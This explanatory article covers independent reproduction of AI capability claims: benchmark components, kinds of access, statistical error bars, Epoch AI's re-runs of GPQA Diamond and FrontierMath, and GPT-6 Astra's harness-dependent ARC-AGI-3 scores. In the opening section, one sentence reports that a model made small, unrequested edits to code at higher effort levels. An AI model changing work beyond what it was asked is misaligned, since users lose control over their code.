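# Independent reproduction of AI capability claims: language-model agents, robots and self-driving cars

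## What an outsider needs in order to check a capability claim

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system achieves a stated result on a stated task. Language-model developers report the share of test questions that a model answered correctly, robotics companies report how often a robot finished a chore, and operators of self-driving cars report crashes per million miles. The company that makes the claim has usually done the measuring too. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran most of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in-house. Reproduction is any attempt by people independent of the developer to check a capability claim.

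### What stands behind one score

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks. The best model on the test's public leaderboard is Claude Opus 5, at 30.0%, so Anthropic's claim was a large one. Anyone who wants to reproduce the score has to match six things.

An outsider needs the same version of the model that the developer tested. Anthropic tested the final snapshot of Fable 5.1 (a snapshot is a copy of the model saved during training). The safeguards must match too, because Anthropic offers the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under two names with different safeguards. On a related test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

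A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it prompts, tools and memory and controls when it stops. Anthropic used its own harness, Claude Code, in a stripped-down mode. The public leaderboard pairs Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's harness, Codex, so the gap between those two entries could come from the models, the harnesses or both.

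The test has 70 tasks, which working scientists wrote and reviewed. The version number matters because test owners repair and replace tasks over time. Evaluators also sometimes drop tasks. On ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did too badly on the tests.

A grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. Terminal-Bench-Science uses hidden tests that inspect the files the model produced. When a task has no single right answer, evaluators often use another language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can affect the score more than the choice of model being tested. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, which grades research reports, a different judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking.

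The compute budget is how much computation the model may use on a task. Evaluators set it through an effort level, a time limit or a cap on output length. Fable 5.1 ran at maximum effort here, which is not always the best setting. Its score on the coding test FrontierCode peaked at medium effort because at higher levels the model made small, unrequested edits, which the grader counted as failures.

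The last item is the number of trials. A trial is one complete attempt by a system at a task. Models' outputs are partly random, so a model may solve a task in one trial and fail it in the next. Anthropic ran ten trials per task, 700 in all, and averaged the results.

Claims about robots and cars have similar parts. A robot's arm, cameras and control software serve as the harness, and the grader is often a person watching. For a crash rate, the tasks are whatever trips the cars happened to make, and the grading rule is the definition of "crash". The rate also depends on exposure, which is the miles driven or other measure of use by which the analyst divides the number of crashes.

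### Re-runs, re-tests and re-analyses

In a re-run, someone else operates the same system on the same test, which can expose a bug, a lucky result or a setting that the developer left out of the announcement. A re-run cannot show that the test measures what its name suggests. If a model met the questions during training, the outsider will get the same inflated score as the developer. Anthropic says this may have happened on ArXivMath, where Mythos 5.1 scored above 91%, because the problems come from papers of June 2026, a month that the training data may cover.

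A re-test tries the same system on new tasks or in a new place, where memorised answers won't help, to see whether the claim holds more widely. A lower score could mean that it doesn't, or only that the new tasks are harder. A tester can tell which by running other systems on both sets of tasks and checking whether their scores fall as much.

A re-analysis recalculates a claimed result from the raw data, without operating the system. For self-driving cars it is often the only practical option, since an outsider cannot drive a company's fleet for millions of miles. It can reveal a wrong denominator, an exclusion that favors the claim or an unfair comparison group. But it relies on the original records, so it misses any crash that nobody logged.

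Other sciences use slightly different terms. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, which is close to a re-analysis. It uses "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data on the same question, as a re-run does. "Generalizability" is the extent to which a result applies in other settings, which is mostly what a re-test examines.

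### Kinds of access

Which of these an outsider can attempt depends on what they can access. The most common arrangement is API access, which means using a model over the internet on the developer's or a host's computers, without holding its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes ordinary API querying as black-box access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs but cannot see the model's internals. That is enough for a re-run if the tasks and the harness are public.

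API access leaves the evaluator relying on the developer to serve the model named in the claim. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this went wrong with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some test prompts outright. Inside Claude Code, they passed such prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log. The testing company Vals AI met a similar problem with the next version. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 85.02% if answers that needed a substitute model count, and 79.03% if they count as failures. Owners of private tests also worry that the questions will leak. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a secret set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts for 30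 days. API access also covers only what a company chooses to offer, so Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of many models, has no results of its own for models that developers use only internally.

Downloadable weights remove most of this dependence. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters, examine its internals, and run the identical model again next year. Large models need expensive hardware, though, so many evaluators rent a copy from a hosting company, which adds another source of error. When Epoch AI tried several open models through different hosts, some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. One host ran a model at the same reasoning effort regardless of the level requested.

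Checking a claim about a robot also requires physical hardware. The robot policy, the trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, works through one particular arm and camera arrangement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that even changing the control rate changes the system under evaluation. A strict re-run may therefore require visiting the original laboratory or closely copying its equipment, and work done on a different setup becomes more like a re-test.

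To re-analyze a result, an outsider needs the raw records: each answer with its grade, each robot trial with its outcome, and each crash with the corresponding mileage. Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the tests it runs itself, so a reader can look up what a model wrote and how the grader scored it, which an average alone would not show.

Some developers also give selected outsiders confidential access inside the company, which can include unreleased models and internal measurements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers do give more access, they generally use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They may also limit how much the evaluator sees. *How frontier AI companies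 could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the example of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, which read the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models under a limit on the rate of queries. Confidential access probably lets an outsider check more than any other kind of access does, but a second outsider usually cannot repeat the check, so the public has to trust the evaluator.

### How much results vary by chance

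Suppose an outsider has everything and gets a different number. The difference may be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and asks how far the score on this draw is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. If each answer is right or wrong, $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of questions, the typical distance, called the standard error, is

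$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 77% on the 198 questions of the science test GPQA Diamond, the formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 198} \approx 0.030$, or 3 points. A 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 71% to 83%. Over many fresh draws of questions, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 6,800 questions.

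To compare two scores from separate tests, the analyst combines their standard errors:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of their difference is 4.2 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 8.3. Two models scoring near 77% on tests of this length must therefore differ by more than 8 points to count as different by the usual standard. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a common shortcut, but it is too strict, because these intervals would overlap until the gap reached nearly 12 points. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings for one open model on GPQA Diamond, got averages from 74% to 80%, and could not distinguish them statistically.

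An analyst can do better when both models answered the same questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and Miller's paired formula takes out that shared part:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the question-by-question correlation between the two models' results. With $r = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 8.3 points to just under 6. An outsider needs either $r$ or the individual results to calculate this, which is another reason to want the raw records.

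Robot tests are much smaller. For a robot that succeeds in 8 of 15 trials, the simple formula becomes unreliable, and at the extremes it breaks down: ten successes in ten trials would have a standard error of zero, as if failure were impossible. Statisticians use the Wilson interval instead, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) sets out with $z = 1.96$ as

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

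If a robot succeeds in 8 of 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 30% to 75%. Even with 10 successes in 10 trials, the interval extends down to about 72%. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each, and the experiment would still miss the difference one time in five.

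All these formulas assume independent trials, but repeated attempts at one task are not independent. For the Fable 5.1 score of 52.6% over 700 trials, the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points, while Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5. The reported error is larger because a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so a tenth attempt at the same task adds little information. The 700 trials carry about as much information as 120 to 200 independent ones. Miller found the same effect in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, where the correct standard error was up to three times the naive one. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models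 are 40 to 60% too small.

Repeating each question is still worthwhile in a re-run. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from the model's randomness. Repeating questions reduces only the second part. In a re-run, both parties use the same questions, so the first part does not affect the comparison, and enough repeats can show that even a small discrepancy is real. In a re-test on new questions, the first part remains, and only adding more questions will reduce it.

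### Four possible outcomes

An outsider's result confirms a claim when the two agree within the uncertainty of both measurements. The National Academies apply much the same standard to replication in general. The measurements must also be precise enough to reveal any serious disagreement.

A capability claim is narrowed when it holds only under conditions the announcement did not make clear, such as one harness or one kind of road, or when the effect is real but smaller than stated. It is reversed when the evidence supports the opposite conclusion, such as when a system said to be safer than human drivers is found to crash more often than they do.

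To decide whether a capability claim holds, an outsider needs enough trials and enough information about what was tested. If a second laboratory gets 5 successes in 15 trials where the first got 8, the success rate has fallen from 53% to 33%. The margin of error on that difference is about 35 points, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim. More trials would help in that case, but not when an evaluator cannot find out which model answered or an analyst has a count of crashes without the mileage.

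## Epoch AI's re-runs of a science test and a mathematics test

Anyone can compare Epoch AI's test scores with the developers' own. The two usually agree on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test. In 2025, however, they differed on FrontierMath, a test of unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had announced a score above 25% for its o3 model, and Epoch AI got about 10%.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is easy to re-run. The evaluator sends the model a question, four possible answers and an instruction on how to reply, and a short program reads the chosen letter from the reply. But evaluators word the instruction differently and use different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 in four public code libraries that include the test.

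To learn whether developers' scores survive such differences, Epoch AI took eight developers and picked the best-performing model from each that it had already run itself. It then divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own measurement:

$$z = \frac{\text{announced score} - \text{Epoch AI's score}}{SE}$$

A $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction would count as a real difference by the usual 5% standard.

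| Model | Developer | Announced (%) | Epoch AI (%) | SE | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
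| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

No model came near the threshold, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. It checked the other seven developers' own published scores.

The comparison would catch a large exaggeration but could easily miss a small one. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, it can detect an announced score that is too high only if the excess is at least 4 to 6 points. Six of the eight announced scores were above Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because six or more would be higher about one time in seven by chance alone. The standard errors are also larger than they need to be for checking a re-run, because both sides used the same questions.

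Epoch AI did find one clear mismatch earlier. Anthropic announced a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. That makes $z$ about 3.3, and chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly once in a thousand tries. The model isn't in the table because the Anthropic entry there is Opus 4.1, a later and stronger model.

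Epoch AI attributes the ten-point difference to different evaluation settings. It could not identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt and temperature. In Epoch AI's own results, a formatting rule lowered three small models' scores to between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because its grading program gives no credit for a reply that doesn't state the answer in the required format. It is unknown whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost points for formatting.

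### The same weights on different hosts

Evaluators who rent an open model depend on the company hosting it. Epoch AI found that faults at the host were the biggest source of errors in evaluations. It ran five open models on GPQA Diamond, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and the Chinese model GLM-4.6, and varied only the host. Every model's score differed between hosts, some more than others.

Some hosts returned empty answers or stopped partway through an answer before reaching the permitted length. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. A model that reaches the limit before it states an answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was good. Because gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to work through the test properly, Epoch AI dropped the hosts whose limits were too low for that.

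Hosts also refused requests when too many arrived at once. Epoch AI marked a question wrong after three failed requests, so an overloaded server could make a model look less capable. The ignored reasoning setting, which affected gpt-oss-120B on Amazon Bedrock, was the hardest fault to detect. Bedrock did not receive the setting correctly from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Epoch AI could see the fault only because it had run the model at low, medium and high effort.

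These results overstate the errors in published scores, because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in order to compare hosts. For the scores on its website, it normally retries until the errors are gone, which takes time and money. Evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI ran it only four times to save money, even though OpenRouter had donated credits. Hosts also served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so the problem is worst when a model is new and people most want results.

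Evaluators who run a model's weights on their own computers don't need a host, but they still have to choose the software to run them. An outdated template for formatting the conversation can lower the score, and how the operator splits the model across chips has a small, measurable effect. The developer's own service is a useful reference point, but it often offers weaker guarantees about what happens to the questions, which matters if the test is secret.

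To protect the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, Epoch AI ran the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V3.2 through the American host Fireworks instead of through DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model did equally well on public tests through either service, but Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI used only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

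Closed models cause similar trouble. In one run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of 290 problems still had no answer after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model scored 10%, so the unanswered 7% could have changed the result considerably. Requests to GPT-5.2 Pro through OpenAI's API kept timing out, so Epoch AI's staff ran the test manually on the ChatGPT website, as *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes.

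### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems specially for the test. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. The original collection had 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI later added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems.

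In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model o3 had solved a little over 25% of the mathematics problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Dataconomy reported that o3 scored around 10% in Epoch AI's run.

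The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's score probably came from an early set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290. For tests of those lengths, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points.

One possible explanation is that the two organisations tested different models. OpenAI confirmed the difference to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had measured the December model on its own puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1. The foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December model scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with far more. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. These figures don't isolate the effect of changing the model, because the December version also had more computation.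 OpenAI had also trained that version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the released version directly on that data.

OpenAI also cited the change of model in response to the FrontierMath result. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the production version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, according to Dataconomy.

Another explanation is that OpenAI gave the model more help. At the December announcement, its research chief Mark Chen attributed the score above 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI may also have used a stronger harness. Epoch AI's harness lets a model run Python code and use up to one million tokens per problem, counting both input and output. Until November 2025 the limit was 100,000 tokens, which Epoch AI raised because models were increasingly running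 out. A model that needed very long reasoning would therefore have been at a disadvantage in the April run.

OpenAI's smaller model o3-mini had already shown the same pattern, with OpenAI reporting 32% and Epoch AI measuring 11%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run. In a comment on the blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer described it as extremely long, with the model repeatedly catching its own mistakes and backtracking. Glazer was fairly sure that the public had no way to get that level of performance from o3-mini.

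The third possibility is that the 180 problems were easier than the 290, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. A score of 25% on the smaller set means the model solved 45 problems. If the 290 included all 180 and the model failed all 110 additional problems, it would still have scored about 16% on the larger set.

More computation or a stronger harness looks like the best explanation, because OpenAI's announcement contained two scores for o3, one at or below 10% and the other at or above 25%, as Glazer noted. The December model therefore did no better than Epoch AI's April result under one group of settings and far better under another. A change of model may have contributed to the difference but isn't needed to explain it. Nobody outside OpenAI could separate the effects, since Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs and did not know exactly how they worked.

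Epoch AI's re-run was consistent with OpenAI's lower score and showed that customers should not expect the higher one from the product they could use. It did not show that the higher score was false, because checking that would have required the December model, OpenAI's harness and the same computing budget.

In the same month, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, but the ranked version was not the one developers could download. Epoch AI's comparison did support the model's reported GPQA Diamond score.

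### OpenAI's ownership of the problems

When OpenAI announced the o3 score, few people knew how closely it was involved with the test. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to produce the 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the funding, which OpenAI gave only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement.

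The obvious worry was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, although it had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but told readers that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Training on the answers would not easily explain why o3 scored so much lower in Epoch AI's run, though, because OpenAI had access to most of those problems too. If the released model had memorised their answers, it should have scored high there as well.

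Later models provide a better check, because Epoch AI has published separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and those whose solutions it doesn't. A model that had learned the answers should do better on the first group. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had also done better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see, solving 10 of 20, compared with 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. This is reassuring about those two models, but the groups are small and the results don't show what happened with o3.

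OpenAI's ownership also limits who can repeat FrontierMath. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions and answers to anyone else. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI publishes its full logs. It also publishes the code, according to its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), though this may differ slightly from the code it ran. For FrontierMath, the public can read the models' work on only ten sample problems, so everyone else has to trust Epoch AI's run, much as Epoch AI had to trust OpenAI's.

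### The error audit and current scores

Both organisations relied on the same answer key, which contained many mistakes. An early sign was a nonsensical formula in one of the public examples. The blogger whose post Glazer commented on found it in early 2025 after about five minutes of reading. The example had been online for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the error. Almost all the other problems were secret, so outside readers could not check them.

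Epoch AI corrected a few mistakes as it noticed them. In January 2026 it fixed the grader for one Tier 4 problem and the statement of another, and adjusted several models' scores. It then carried out a broader review, using AI models to help find suspect problems. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, the final share was 42%.

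Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 deleted problems in the first three tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 deleted in Tier 4. The collection now has 338 problems. Model rankings stayed similar, but all scores rose.

In the first three tiers of version 1, 43% of the problems were faulty, so if a model cannot get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score was about 57%. Epoch AI now corrects for this when it combines old scores into its index of model capabilities, by treating that maximum as a perfect score. This method would raise Epoch AI's score for o3 from 10% to about 18% and OpenAI's from 25% to about 44%. The adjustment is rough, since the early set of 180 problems may have had a different error rate. It does not resolve the dispute over o3, because OpenAI's score is still two and a half times as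 high as Epoch AI's.

The correction matters more for the models that came just before the audit. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first three tiers of version 1, where the highest possible score was 57%, so it had solved nearly nine-tenths of the problems it could get credit for. The 50% score alone wrongly suggested that half the test was still too hard for it, and re-running version 1 without error would have given the same impression.

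On the corrected test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public, so that score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it is now so easy that it no longer separates the best models, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

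Epoch AI has since introduced a test that avoids some of these difficulties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems from a public website of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved as of August 2026, so there is no answer key for a developer to buy or an author to get wrong. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof, but people still have to translate the conjecture into Lean correctly. Every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the full test. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

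## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%

The owner of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games, ran GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses and published both results. Astra scored 62.7% under one and 99.9% under the other. These results make the harness's contribution clearer than it was with o3, where nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much the harness had added to the higher score. OpenAI included the 99.9% score in its launch announcement on 3 September 2026.

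### The games and the scoring

The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each of its games takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. On every turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and the grid changes in response. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by experimenting. The first level of a game is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, which later levels combine with others. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished.

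The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people playing for the first time. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median among those who completed it, and $a$ is the model's own count, the score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level scores 25% on that level. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, where finishing would earn only 4%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game the last level accounts for a third of the total, so a model that finishes only the first four can score at most 67%. Thinking between moves costs money but doesn't count as an action. A model that scores 62.7% may therefore have finished more than 62.7% of the levels, some of them inefficiently.

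ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to score commercial models and reserves another 55 for a prize competition. Official scores never come from the public games, because anyone can prepare for them. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. It also suspects that models have learned the format of its older tests. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colors that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt didn't mention the colors or the test.

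Because the scored games are secret, ARC Prize has to run them itself. Its testing policy requires a model's provider to agree not to retain test data, and the model gets no web search because that could leak the games. Outsiders can download ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* and run a model on the 25 public games, and *Schema* (2026) tests its own system on all of them. For the other sets, ARC Prize releases only overall scores, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes.

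A model's score on the public games also may not predict its score on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. The early results fit the paper better. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones.

### What each harness lets the model remember

Under the Standard harness, the model receives the current grid and a record of earlier turns. It reasons privately, then writes a reply containing an action and any notes for later turns. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the record, but discards the private reasoning, so the model can't read it on later turns. The model has no tools, such as a code interpreter.

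The harness also drops the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's July account. A grid has 4,096 cells, so only about 42 grids fit, even at one character per cell. In a long game, the model loses the record of its early experiments unless it keeps restating what it learned from them.

ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action and no notes, which left them with nothing to carry forward. In June it rewrote the prompt to state explicitly that the model would see its reply again (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Their scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

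The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for long conversations, and OpenAI has two. Its API keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns and lets the model use it again, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, the API also replaces the older part with a summary instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. Both features are available to any customer, and neither contains instructions for playing the games.

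ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under each harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
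| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra's worst score with the adapter is 34 points above its best score without it. Effort makes a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the adapter.

The bottom row is odd because Astra did twice as well under the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If Astra produced no private reasoning in the bottom row's run with the adapter, the adapter had none to preserve, and most of the 61-point gain would have to come from compaction. This is only a guess, because ARC Prize did not test compaction and preserved reasoning separately.

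The adapter runs were also cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the game again on every turn. Across the public and semi-private games, they were about 3.7 times as fast. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The twelve runs cost about $358,000 in total at list prices. Each exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a single run, and according to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than that. ARC Prize accepts API credits from the companies it tests, so it may not have paid the full price. It runs each configuration only once, so the difference between 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort could easily be chance.

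### OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had argued for these two settings in July, when its best model was GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which surprised OpenAI because the model could finish commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize had already analyzed 160 recorded attempts by two older models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Prompted by that work, OpenAI looked at Sol's attempts and found that the model was trying to understand the game from scratch after every move.

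Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders ran Sol on the 25 public games for OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. They estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI could do this because ARC Prize had published the harness, the recordings and some of the games. But its result was easy to misread. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that had just given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the record, although Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 only at high effort, because the testing window was short (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

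François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. In a reply that The Decoder reported, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general API settings that every customer could use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered the differences acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

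### Which harness is fairer

ARC Prize originally wanted no special harness. It argued that a generally intelligent system should cope with an unfamiliar game without outside help, as human testers had, and that identical conditions allow a fair comparison between companies. It also had evidence that special harnesses can produce misleading results. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the public games. On a variant of one game it raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. Much of the improvement seemed to come from what the researchers knew about particular games.

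That evidence doesn't count against retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI did not design for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures a version of the product that nobody needs to use. The comparison with people also supports keeping the reasoning, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

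The Standard harness isn't completely neutral either. It favors models that write good notes, as the June change to the prompt showed. The Decoder also said ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API, which lacked features the Claude API already offered.

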